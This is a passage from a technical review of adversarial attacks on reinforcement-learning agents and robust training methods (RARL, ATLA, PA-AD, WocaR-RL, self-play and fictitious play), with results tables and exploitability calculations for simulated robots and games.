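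The resistant agents had changed their general driving style, sending far more commands at the limits of the permitted range, such as full power forwards or a full turn. In a comparison of 20 agents without adversarial training, those that did this most often were also the hardest to attack. This habit probably protects against more kinds of disturbance than learning to cope with one strange posture would. Lee and colleagues point out that it would also wear out a physical machine faster.

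The adversary's task was harder here than in You Shall Not Pass. It controlled two numbers instead of a whole body, and it had to bring the robot to a particular place, while a blocker only needs the runner to fail. The robot saw its true position and could correct its course at the next step. The new adversaries may also have been poorly trained. Even so, the result shows that retraining sometimes removes a weakness without leaving another that the same attack method can find. The only way to check whether it has done so for a given agent is to attack that agent again.

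### Attackers with limited access

Many attackers cannot practise for 20 million steps, which would take 44 hours of continuous robot time at the walker's 0.008 seconds per step. The attacker therefore needs a simulator and an exact or close copy of the agent. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) add in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that an attacker may control the opposing agent only partly, and that the opposing agent's behaviour may be easy to detect. For example, a referee would easily notice a blocker that never gets up.

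In some deployments, these limits are enough to defeat the argument. But developers should be careful about relying on them, because attackers have succeeded with little information. Lee and colleagues compared adversaries that saw the robot's sensor readings and commands with adversaries that saw only the commands and the distance to the attacker's target. In the simpler of two driving tasks, the adversaries with less information succeeded about 11 times per episode, compared with about 6 for those with more. Results varied a lot between training runs, but hiding the sensor readings did not protect the agent. Lee and colleagues suspect that the commands already contained what the adversary needed, and that the extra readings only made learning harder.

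An attacker may not need to be the agent's opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked StarCraft II agents using bystander units that belonged to neither side and had no access to the agents' rewards. On four maps, trained bystanders reduced the agents' win rates from at least 95% to at most 10%.

Attackers can also practise on one agent and attack another. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied adversaries that remove some of an agent's available moves in small poker games and other settings, and found that the attacks transferred between agents. Guo and colleagues' StarCraft work suggests that an attacker who cannot see the target's rewards could similarly train in a version of the game where they are visible and then play the real one. Transfer is unreliable, and the Go adversary had trouble with an older network, but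 an attacker can test several candidates and needs only one that works.

### Disturbances with nobody behind them

A worst-case score would be misleading for a robot that will face only wind and worn joints, because nothing is looking for its weaknesses. Deliberate disturbances can be much more harmful than random ones. In *When Actions Disappear*, a trained adversary was 2.2 times as effective as random removal of moves in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531 states.

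It is hard to know which errors are realistic. Developers who simulate sensor errors usually draw them independently at each step, perhaps with a constant bias for the whole episode, while real errors may drift over time and affect several sensors together. Quick and colleagues trained one wind farm controller on independent noise plus a constant bias. They then exposed it to an adversary with the same maximum bias, which could shift each reading by at most a tenth of that maximum per step. At worst, the turbines produced 39% less power than they would have without any steering. In one case, the adversary made the rear turbine's power output read zero, among other false readings, and the controller responded with angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine.

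A controller from one of the adversarial rounds still produced 7.9% more power than unsteered turbines in its worst test. The comparison used the strongest adversaries from each training method rather than new ones trained against that controller, so its true worst-case gain may be smaller. Quick and colleagues also warn that repeating the training with different random seeds would almost certainly change the results.

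An adversary can be a useful search tool even where no attacker exists, because it finds failures that random noise would rarely produce. The search does not measure how often those failures will happen, so a developer who knows that a particular pattern of sensor errors is dangerous still has to estimate how often it will occur before deciding whether to guard against it by making the controller worse in normal weather.

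### The loss of ordinary performance

Training for robustness often reduces everyday performance. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) found that robots with ordinary training performed best in real-world conditions. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer techniques had solved the problem in autonomous driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. The techniques helped a little, but the loss of ordinary accuracy was still an order of magnitude larger than the gain in robustness.

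Both studies examine small changes to a network's inputs, which differ from an opponent that plans over a whole episode. But agents trained against learned adversaries also do worse when they aren't under attack. The retrained runner lost 57% of games to a normal blocker, up from 48%. In the StarCraft experiments with bystanders, retraining raised one team's win rate under attack from 0 to 80% but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

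Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. When the runner trained against both opponents, its win rate fell by 9 percentage points against the normal blocker and rose by 77 against the first adversary. On those numbers, retraining raises the overall win rate if more than about one game in ten involves an attack. But if the attacker trains a new adversary, the 77-point gain disappears, and retraining isn't worthwhile however often attacks occur. The objection is therefore strongest against training on a single known attack, where the agent performs worse in ordinary games and may gain little lasting protection.

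A policy with good worst-case protection also gives something up against weak opponents. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines this loss as the difference between the best achievable payoff against a particular opponent and the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium policy picks each move a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it averages 0 points, while always playing paper would earn 1 point per game. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and take 1 point per game back. There are compromises: playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock the rest earns two-thirds of a point against the constant rock player and risks losing only one-third. (Several training methods make compromises of this kind.)

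The frequency of attacks also depends on the agent. Attackers have little reason to target a policy that nobody can exploit, and are more likely to try once a weakness is published. Developers who judge the risk by the number of attacks so far may underestimate it, because few people may have looked for weaknesses.

### Does the preparation ever end?

If every retrained agent has a new best-responding adversary, training against the next attacker only postpones the problem. In the extreme case of rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock loses to paper, so it retrains and plays scissors. The next adversary plays rock, the agent switches to paper, and after one more round it is back at rock. However many times it retrains, the agent is no harder to exploit, because it beats the previous adversary but loses every game to the next one.

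*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed analytically that repeated retraining can fail to converge even in simple two-player zero-sum games. In its experiments, convergence was hard to achieve, and the resulting policies were still vulnerable.

One response is to repair the agent after each attack instead of trying to predict attacks. The threat model in *PATROL* lets the defender update the agent after observing many losses. A game company can probably accept those losses, but a maker of driverless cars cannot wait for many crashes. Developers can instead try to find attacks before adversaries use them. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) takes this approach in the simulated company network with the scripted attackers BLine and Meander. When attackers gain new actions, the method trains new attackers against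 the existing defenders, then adapts the defenders to them.

A Nash equilibrium would end the regress altogether. If $\pi^*$ is the agent's part of an equilibrium and $\nu^*$ the adversary's, then

$$J(\pi^*, \nu) \ \ge\ J(\pi^*, \nu^*) \quad \text{for every permitted adversary } \nu$$

because $\nu^*$ is already a best response to $\pi^*$. The agent does not need to have met a future adversary, or even to have anticipated its style of attack. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that mixes the three moves equally averages 0 against everyone, and further retraining has nothing to repair.

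In large games, however, training methods find equilibria only approximately, if at all. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers froze agents from several two-player training methods and trained a new opponent against each until it stopped improving. The new opponents eventually won more than half their games against every method's agents, although some methods' agents were harder to exploit than others.

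An approximation can still be useful if it reduces how much an attacker can gain, even if not to zero. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tracked this amount during the training of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained to exploit an early version of Solly, taken after 10,000 training steps, earned about 1 unit per round. Against later versions, they earned about 0.25. These opponents used small networks, and a stronger one might have earned more, but their gains fell as Solly trained, unlike in the rock-paper-scissors cycle.

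Progress was less steady in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), where one experiment repeatedly added a new attacker and then adjusted the defence, on a map with 200 locations. New attackers captured flags in the first and third rounds, and the defence stopped all captures in the second and fourth. The defence could not adapt fully in the sixth round, but after the seventh it again allowed no captures. The attackers in this experiment followed a limited set of rules, which a defence can eventually cover, whereas Quick and colleagues' adversaries could learn whatever the error limits allowed. Quick and colleagues' alternating rounds of training showed no sign of converging, and they think it likely that none of their training methods ever would.

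## Training alongside one learned adversary

In the retraining experiments so far, one side finished learning before the other began. Developers can shorten these rounds until the two sides effectively learn together. The program updates the agent a few times, then the adversary a few times, and keeps alternating throughout training. If the agent learns to withstand one kind of push, the adversary soon starts trying others.

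### Pushing the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied this scheme, known as RARL, to simulated robots. The researchers were concerned more with the gap between simulation and reality than with attackers. A real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or a real torso heavier. Such errors act on the robot much like extra forces, so the researchers reasoned that an agent trained to withstand the most damaging forces would also cope with the errors.

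The adversary pushes at points that the researchers choose. For the walker, it picks a horizontal and a vertical force on each foot at each time step. For HalfCheetah, it pushes the torso and both feet, and for Hopper, a one-legged robot, it pushes only the foot. Developers can aim the adversary at known weak spots, but a walker trained against an adversary that can only push its feet gets no practice with a shove to the torso.

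Both players see the true state, and the game is zero-sum. Training repeats two phases:

1. Freeze the adversary, run a batch of episodes and update the agent's network. Do this $N_\mu$ times.
2. Freeze the agent, run new episodes and update the adversary's network. Do this $N_\nu$ times.

Pinto and colleagues repeated the cycle 500 times for most robots.

The adversaries learned to plan. In one task, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up more to stay under the pole, and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have helped the agent slow down.

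Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task with the adversary and 50 without. In undisturbed tests, the best walker trained with the adversary scored 5,854, and the best trained without it scored 5,418. On HalfCheetah, the best scores were 5,444 with the adversary and 5,093 without. On the other three tasks, the best scores with the adversary were equal or very slightly lower. Adversarial training therefore did little or no harm to performance in normal conditions here, unlike in the retraining experiments with the runner.

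The researchers also froze the agents and trained a new adversary against each. The RARL agents kept more of their return, and they also performed better under most changes to mass and friction. Both results are encouraging, and training a new adversary against a frozen agent is the right kind of test. But the new adversaries were similar to those used in training, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

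### The best attack on the sensors

RARL changes what happens to the robot. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) covers attacks on what the robot senses, using a framework called the *state-adversarial decision process*. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the agent a false state $\tilde s$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{B}(s)$, such as all readings within $\epsilon$ of the true one. The agent chooses its action based on $\tilde s$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$.

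If the agent is frozen, the adversary faces a decision process of its own, in which its action is the choice of $\tilde s$. The transition function is

$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \tilde s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The adversary's reward is

$$\hat R(s, \tilde s, s') = -\,\frac{\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, R(s, a, s')}{\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)}$$

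The fraction is the agent's average reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$. Several actions may lead to the same next state, so the average weights each action's reward by how likely the action was. A choice outside $\mathcal{B}(s)$ receives a large negative constant, so the best adversary never makes one. The optimal policy in this new process is the most damaging observation attack possible on the frozen agent.

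A neural network outputs a shift, and the program clips it to the budget. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 111 sensor readings. An ordinary agent's return was 5,687 without an attack and 5,261 under random noise. The strongest earlier attack lowered the return to 268, and the robot barely moved. The learned adversary lowered it to −872 by making the robot run backwards.

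Neural networks are only part of the cause of such weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent that crosses a small grid to reach a target while avoiding traps. The agent used no network and followed an exact table of the best move in each cell. An adversary could still steer it into a trap repeatedly by misreporting the agent's position by one cell.

### Alternating training and memory

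To train a more robust agent, Zhang and colleagues alternated updates as in RARL, with one agent update for each adversary update. They called the method ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries. The agent's problem is harder than in RARL, where the agent always sees the true state. Under a sensor attack, several true states can produce the same reading, even when the adversary is frozen. This makes the problem a *partially observable* decision process, in which the best action usually depends on what happened earlier.

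Memory helps because an agent's past states limit which state it can be in now. Suppose the walker's readings show it leaning well forward, then upright 0.008 seconds later. No torque could have straightened it that fast, so at least one reading must be false. An agent that looks only at the latest reading cannot notice the inconsistency. In the grid task, a controller with just eight memory states almost eliminated the effect of the adversary. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Schott and colleagues add that such networks can detect changes in the environment's dynamics.

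For each training method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and attacked each one in six ways, including with newly trained adversaries. The table gives the returns of the agent with median robustness, first without an attack and then under the attack that lowered its return most. "Smoothing" means a training penalty on policies whose actions change a lot when the readings change slightly.

| Training | Walker2D, no attack | Walker2D, worst attack | Ant, no attack | Ant, worst attack |
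|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,472 | 1,086 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 2,785 | 1,259 | 5,696 | −513 |
| Gradient attacks | 4,058 | 733 | 3,469 | −672 |
| Smoothing alone | 4,487 | 2,908 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 3,138 | 2,213 | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,920 | 3,219 | 5,612 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothing | 3,842 | 3,239 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Training with a learned adversary doubled the walker's worst-case return compared with ordinary training, while training on gradient attacks lowered it. Memory made little difference by itself but helped considerably when combined with the adversary. On Ant, training with the learned adversary helped little until the researchers added smoothing. This may be because an adversary that has to choose 111 numbers at every step rarely finds the most damaging attacks, so the agent gets little practice against them.

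### Choosing the action first

A false reading does harm only through the action it causes, and there are usually far fewer actions than readings. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, used this fact to divide the attack between two components, in a method called PA-AD:

- The *director* decides how the agent's action should change. It learns by reinforcement learning and receives the negative of the agent's reward.
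- The *actor* finds a false reading that brings about this change. It doesn't learn. It uses the agent's own network to search the permitted readings for one that moves the action as far as possible in the director's direction.

For robots, the director chooses a target action, and the actor looks for the permitted reading whose resulting action comes closest to it. The walker's director therefore chooses six numbers instead of 17. The reduction is much larger in Atari video games, where the agent observes an image with thousands of pixels but has at most 18 actions. The director has to learn which actions will hurt the agent later in the episode, but not which pixel changes produce them.

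Sun and colleagues proved that this division can, in principle, still produce the best possible attack. At least one of the best attacks always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in a single direction, so the adversary only needs to find that direction. In practice, the actor's search is approximate.

Unlike the attack used in ATLA, PA-AD needs the agent's weights. An outside attacker may not have them, but developers training their own agent always do. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) found a similar advantage in a simulated football game where the adversary was an opposing team. Adversaries that could see the target network's internal activations did as well after 5 million training steps as adversaries without this access did after 50 million.

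PA-AD was much stronger than the older learned attack against agents that take images as input. In the Atari game Pong, an ordinary agent scored the maximum of 21 points. With the same number of training steps, the older attack reduced this only to 20, while PA-AD reduced it to −21, the lowest possible score. On Ant, PA-AD lowered an ordinary agent's return to −2,580, compared with −872 for the older attack. On HalfCheetah, however, the older attack did slightly more damage.

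Sun and colleagues then attacked the most robust ATLA agents, which had memory and smoothing. They also trained their own agents by alternating with PA-AD instead of the older adversary, and called this method PA-ATLA.

| Robot | ATLA agent, older attack | ATLA agent, PA-AD | PA-ATLA agent, older attack | PA-ATLA agent, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2D | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
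| HalfCheetah | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The ATLA agent for Ant had seemed robust, with a worst-case return of 3,765, but an attack that appeared within a year reduced that return by 94%. The attack budget was the same, and only the method of searching for attacks had improved.

PA-ATLA agents did much better than ATLA agents against PA-AD, but on Hopper they too did worse against a kind of adversary they had not trained with. The PA-ATLA agent earned 2,521 against PA-AD, the kind it had trained with, and only 1,529 against the older kind. Its worst return was 297 points higher than the ATLA agent's 1,232, whereas a test with PA-AD alone would have shown a gain of 1,289.

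### Estimating the worst case without an adversary

A learned adversary needs its own episodes, which can roughly double the amount of training. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced WocaR-RL, which replaces the adversary with a second critic that estimates the agent's return under the worst attack.

An ordinary critic learns from recorded steps. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the critic moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the agent's next action. The worst-case critic $\underline{Q}$ assumes that an attacker will choose $a'$, within limits:

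$$\underline{Q}(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', a')$$

$A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that some permitted false reading could make the agent take in $s'$. Suppose the walker has just earned 2 points and would normally choose an action worth 100 points from here on, but a false reading could make it choose one worth only 60. With a discount of 0.99, the ordinary critic's target is 101 and the worst-case critic's is about 61. The 60 includes the effect of attacks at later steps, because the critic learned it the same way. Liang and colleagues proved that repeating this update, when it is computed exactly, leads to the true worst-case return of the current policy.

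The program finds the set of actions by calculating how far each neuron's output can move when the readings vary within the budget. It works through the network layer by layer until it has an upper and a lower limit for each torque. These limits may include torques that no false reading can cause, which would make the estimate too pessimistic. A poorly trained adversary, by contrast, makes an agent look safer than it is. But the worst-case critic is also a neural network, and its estimates can be wrong in either direction.

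The agent then trains to raise both its ordinary return and its worst-case return, with a weight that sets the balance between them. A smoothing penalty discourages large changes of action, and it is heaviest in states where a wrong action would do the most harm. In Pong, these states occur when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

Smoothing alone is not enough, as Liang and colleagues illustrate with two routes home, one of which passes next to a bomb. An agent on that route may hit the bomb even if an attack changes its path only slightly. The worst-case critic gives the route a low value, so the agent learns to take the other one.

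On Walker2D, WocaR-RL achieved 20% more return than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half the training steps and running time. In the Atari game BankHeist, it scored 754 under the PA-AD attack, against 508 for the best of the other robust agents. The PA-ATLA walker hopped on one leg, while the WocaR-RL walker lowered its body. Liang and colleagues suggest that hopping may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker. This is plausible because a low stance should help against many disturbances, but a difference in gait on one robot is weak evidence.

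### Disturbed actions

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, applied the same idea to attacks on actions. The adversary adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the agent's torques, each component of which may be at most $\epsilon$. The attacker can reach every action within $\epsilon$ of the chosen one, so there is no need to calculate limits through the network. For a policy without randomness, the critic's update is

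$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a' + \delta)$$

Nie and colleagues proved that alternating this evaluation with improvements to the policy converges to the policy with the best worst-case return. The proof assumes exact calculations, which neural networks only approximate.

As in WocaR-RL, the agent learns from two critics, one for normal conditions and one for the worst case. The updates based on them can conflict, so that raising one return lowers the other. When they do, one version of the method removes from each update the part that directly opposes the other. Agents trained without this correction did worse on every robot, whether or not they were attacked.

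The comparison included agents trained alongside a learned adversary, using the methods from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019). The table gives returns without an attack and then under the strongest attack in the comparison.

| Training | Ant | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,548 / 719 | 3,953 / 740 | 9,745 / 2,941 |
| Random noise on actions | 5,330 / 2,130 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 11,167 / 2,902 |
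| Learned adversary | 705 / 56 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 1,461 / 676 |
| Adversary-aware critic | 6,228 / 2,853 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The learned adversary severely harmed training on Ant and HalfCheetah. Agents trained with it performed worse than ordinary agents, both in normal conditions and under attack. Agents trained with random noise, a fixed strategy, did far better on both robots. In RARL, by contrast, the adversary slightly improved normal performance. The RARL adversary pushed at a few points, whereas this one could interfere with every action, which may have left the agent little chance to learn.

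The new method did best in every column, although its lead under attack on Walker2D was small compared with the variation between runs. The strongest attack selected disturbances using the same kind of critic that the new method uses in training. Nie and colleagues trained a separate attack critic for each agent, which makes the comparison fairer. However, they did not use reinforcement learning to train an adversary against the finished agents, so the results don't show how the method would perform against such an adversary.

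### How the methods rank now

No recent benchmark compares all these methods. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) provides a software library for testing attacks and defences under the same conditions, and reports results for 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. But all the agents had ordinary training, the attacks were gradient attacks, and the defences were filters that process the sensor readings before they reach the agent. The paper leaves adversarial training for a later version of the library.

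The filters gave mixed results. In a task where the agent lands a spacecraft, averaging the last three readings raised one agent's score under a projected gradient descent attack from 59% of its normal level to 75%. In a motorway driving task, the same filter lowered a similar agent's score under the same attack from 100% to 53%. Two filters that replace suspicious readings pushed every landing agent's score below zero. The attacks were also not designed to counter the filters, so an adversary trained against the agent and filter together might do more damage.

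The only basis for ranking these methods is the papers' own comparisons, each run by the team that developed the newer method. For attacks on the robots' sensors, WocaR-RL generally did best under the PA-AD attack, followed by PA-ATLA and then ATLA. WocaR-RL has not faced a stronger attack than PA-AD in these tests, so its position is no more secure than ATLA's was before PA-AD appeared. RARL and the adversary-aware method defend against other kinds of disturbance, so their scores are not comparable with these.

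### What can go wrong with a single adversary

The ATLA results on Ant show what happens when the training adversary is too weak. Pinto and colleagues warned that an adversary can also be too strong, and limiting its force may not be enough to prevent this. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning to upset it is easier than learning to control it. The adversary then improves faster than the agent, which mostly experiences failure. Training can become unstable and even leave the agent less robust.

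Even a well-matched adversary explores only one line of attack at a time. If pushing the walker's left foot works, the adversary has no reason to try the right foot until the agent has adapted. By then, the agent may have lost some of its resistance to earlier attacks, because nothing in its recent training required it. (One remedy is to train several adversaries and swap them between training runs.)

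Alternating updates may also fail to settle down at all. In 2020, Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in linear-quadratic control, a setting simple enough to analyse exactly. One of their examples has a single number $x$ as its state, which the agent wants to keep near zero:

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7\,x_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t$$

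The agent sets $u_t = -Kx_t$ and the adversary sets $w_t = -Lx_t$, so each has only one number to learn. Substituting these gives

$$x_{t+1} = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)\,x_t$$

The state shrinks towards zero only if the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1. At each step the agent receives a penalty of $x^2 + u^2 - 2.07\,w^2$, which it tries to minimise and the adversary tries to maximise. The last term penalises the adversary for its effort and replaces a budget.

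Suppose the agent starts with $K = -4.6$. Without an adversary, the number in brackets is 0.63, so the system is stable. If the agent then stays fixed while the adversary improves $L$ from zero, the total cost rises with $L$. It rises without limit as $L$ approaches about 2.5, where the system becomes unstable. The adversary therefore has no best response.

A better starting point, $K = -6.6$, avoids this problem but leads to another. The adversary now has a best response, $L = -2.56$, and the system remains stable. If the adversary is then frozen while the agent improves, the agent's cost per step is about $(K^2 - 12.6)\,x^2$. This cost becomes negative if $K$ moves closer to zero than about −3.5, because the penalty on the frozen adversary's effort then exceeds the agent's own losses. The agent can then lower its total cost without limit by letting $x$ shrink ever more slowly, so it exploits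 the frozen adversary by weakening its control until the system is unstable.

Zhang, Hu and Başar used exact gradients and extremely small steps, so neither noisy data nor large updates explain the failures. The second failure does depend on penalising the adversary's effort, whereas RARL limits its force. But in both failures, one side kept optimising against a fixed opponent, which can happen in any alternating scheme with long phases.

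They also found a procedure that works in this setting, in which the adversary trains from scratch until it reaches its best response before every small update to the agent. This matches the order of moves in the max-min criterion, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game, with the agent as leader and the adversary as follower. If the agent starts from a policy that is already stable against its worst-case adversary, such as $K = -6.6$, every later policy is stable too, and training converges to the equilibrium at $K \approx -5.5$.

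For a walking robot, this would mean fully training an adversary before each of the agent's updates. It would also be difficult to find a suitable starting policy, since it must already withstand its worst-case adversary. Some methods reduce the computation by letting both sides learn continuously at very different speeds. The convergence proof for the full procedure covers only linear systems, and with neural networks the developers cannot be sure that the adversary has found its best response.

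## Self-play, equilibrium and exploitability

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, or against a rival that learns at the same time. Its opponents improve as it does, and developers do not have to design an adversary. In the basic version described by Guo and colleagues, a program gives both players the same random policy, trains one of them for a while, copies the trained policy to the other, and repeats until each side wins about half its games. If the players have different roles, such as runner and blocker, the program trains a separate policy for each.

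Developers hope this process ends at a Nash equilibrium, where no permitted adversary, present or future, can push the agent's expected payoff below the value of the game. But an even record in self-play does not prove that training has reached one. Two copies that always play rock in rock-paper-scissors draw every game, yet either would lose every game to an opponent that always plays paper.

### A formula for exploitability

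Let $v$ be the value of the game. The exploitability of an agent's policy $\pi$ is

$$\operatorname{Expl}(\pi) = v - \min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu)$$

Exploitability is never negative, because no policy can guarantee more than the game's value $v$, and it is zero only for an equilibrium policy. In most large games, nobody knows $v$. Liu and colleagues, in their work on attackers with partial control, leave it out and use $-\min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu)$. This shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

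Many papers report a single number for a pair of policies instead. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the amount each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put, and averages these gains. With two players in a zero-sum game, this comes to

$$\operatorname{Expl}(\pi, \nu) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \nu) - \min_{\nu'} J(\pi, \nu')\Big]$$

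This average can mislead a developer who only has to defend one side. A value of 0.1 can mean that both players are slightly exploitable, or that the agent could lose 0.2 while its training adversary has no weakness.

### Mixed strategies

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to calculate all of this by hand. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, as before, the value of the game is 0. Suppose the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it gains $r - s$ per game on average. Always playing rock gains $s - p$, and always playing scissors gains $p - r$. An opponent who mixes moves gains a weighted average of these three numbers, which can't exceed the largest. Since the value of the game is 0, the largest number is the agent's exploitability.

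| Agent's policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Gain from paper | Gain from rock | Gain from scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that randomises between moves is a *mixed strategy*. Here the only unexploitable policy is the even mix, and any policy that always makes the same move has an exploitability of 1.

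The game is also *non-transitive*, because scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors does not beat rock. Head-to-head results can therefore be a poor guide to robustness. An agent that always plays paper earns 0.3 points per game against the 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 mix, so it would beat the mix in a match even though it is more than three times as exploitable.

### Chasing the latest opponent, or the average one

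A learner that always switches to the best response to its latest copy cycles through rock, paper and scissors like the retrained agent described earlier, and its exploitability stays at 1.

Training against each new adversary in turn can ruin a good policy. Guo and colleagues analyse matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match. Suppose the first player shows heads 49% of the time. This policy is almost optimal, since an adversary who always shows heads gains only 0.02 points per game on average. But the best response to that adversary is to show heads every time, which loses every game once the adversary switches to tails. Both players then keep switching between always heads and always tails.

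In *fictitious play*, the learner responds to the average of all its opponent's past play, not just the latest policy. Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts with rock, then in each round plays the best response to its own record so far. If two moves are equally good, it picks the one it is not currently playing.

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
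|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1/9 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1/12 |

After $n$ rounds, the exploitability of the average is exactly $1/n$. Each time the learner plays a move, only the move that beats it gains score against the record, and the learner switches to that move as soon as the two scores are tied. An opponent who played the best single move against the whole record would therefore never be more than one win ahead.

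From the fourth round on, the learner keeps switching moves after playing each one three times in a row, so its latest policy always has an exploitability of 1. Developers who use fictitious play must therefore deploy the average policy. The averages approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, though often more slowly than in this example.

### Neural fictitious self-play

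A program can't keep a count of moves for every posture of a robot, or even for every situation in a large card game. *Neural fictitious self-play* approximates the two parts of fictitious play with two networks. The version that *When Actions Disappear* uses for poker works as follows:

1. A best-response network learns by reinforcement learning from a memory of the latest 20,000 steps of play.
2. Whenever the agent acts on this network's advice, the program may save the action in another memory, which holds 50,000 samples. Every past action has the same chance of being in it, however old it is.
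3. An average-policy network learns to imitate the actions in this second memory.
4. The agent follows the average policy about 90% of the time and the best response otherwise, so its opponents mostly train against the average.

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to disturbances in simulated driving and compared it with RARL. They also found that making the adversary only partly hostile produced more meaningful disturbances, which led to better driving. The resulting policy drove more efficiently and had fewer collisions than ordinary reinforcement learning policies.

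Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, repeated the comparison on a simulated four-lane motorway, where the adversary changes the positions and speeds of nearby cars. Its reward was

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \alpha R_{\text{coop}} - (1-\alpha) R_{\text{agent}}$$

where $R_{\text{coop}}$ rewards small disturbances. In traffic twice as dense as in training, agents trained against a fully hostile fictitious-play adversary ($\alpha = 0$) covered about 1,600 metres, more than agents trained with RARL. With $\alpha = 0.2$ they covered 2,000 metres.

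A simpler method with no learned adversary did better still. It moved the other cars in whichever direction lowered the critic's estimate of future return fastest. At the best setting, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained in the dense traffic itself. Schott and colleagues found that learned adversaries were more damaging when they could make large changes, but had trouble learning when they could make only small ones. The final test used heavier traffic rather than a new adversary, so it measured how well the agents coped with unfamiliar conditions, and an agent could do well on it and still be highly exploitable.

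### Why trained agents miss the equilibrium

Cycling also occurs in games with far more states than rock-paper-scissors. *GARIP* (2026) measured exact exploitability in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Plain self-play cycled, while the paper's method, which limits how far the learner moves from a running average of its past policies, converged. Across a range of settings, the method brought exploitability below 0.1 in 64% of cases, while R-NaD, an established alternative, never did. But with too large a learning step, the new method could fail badly, with an exploitability of 2.21 in the worst case.

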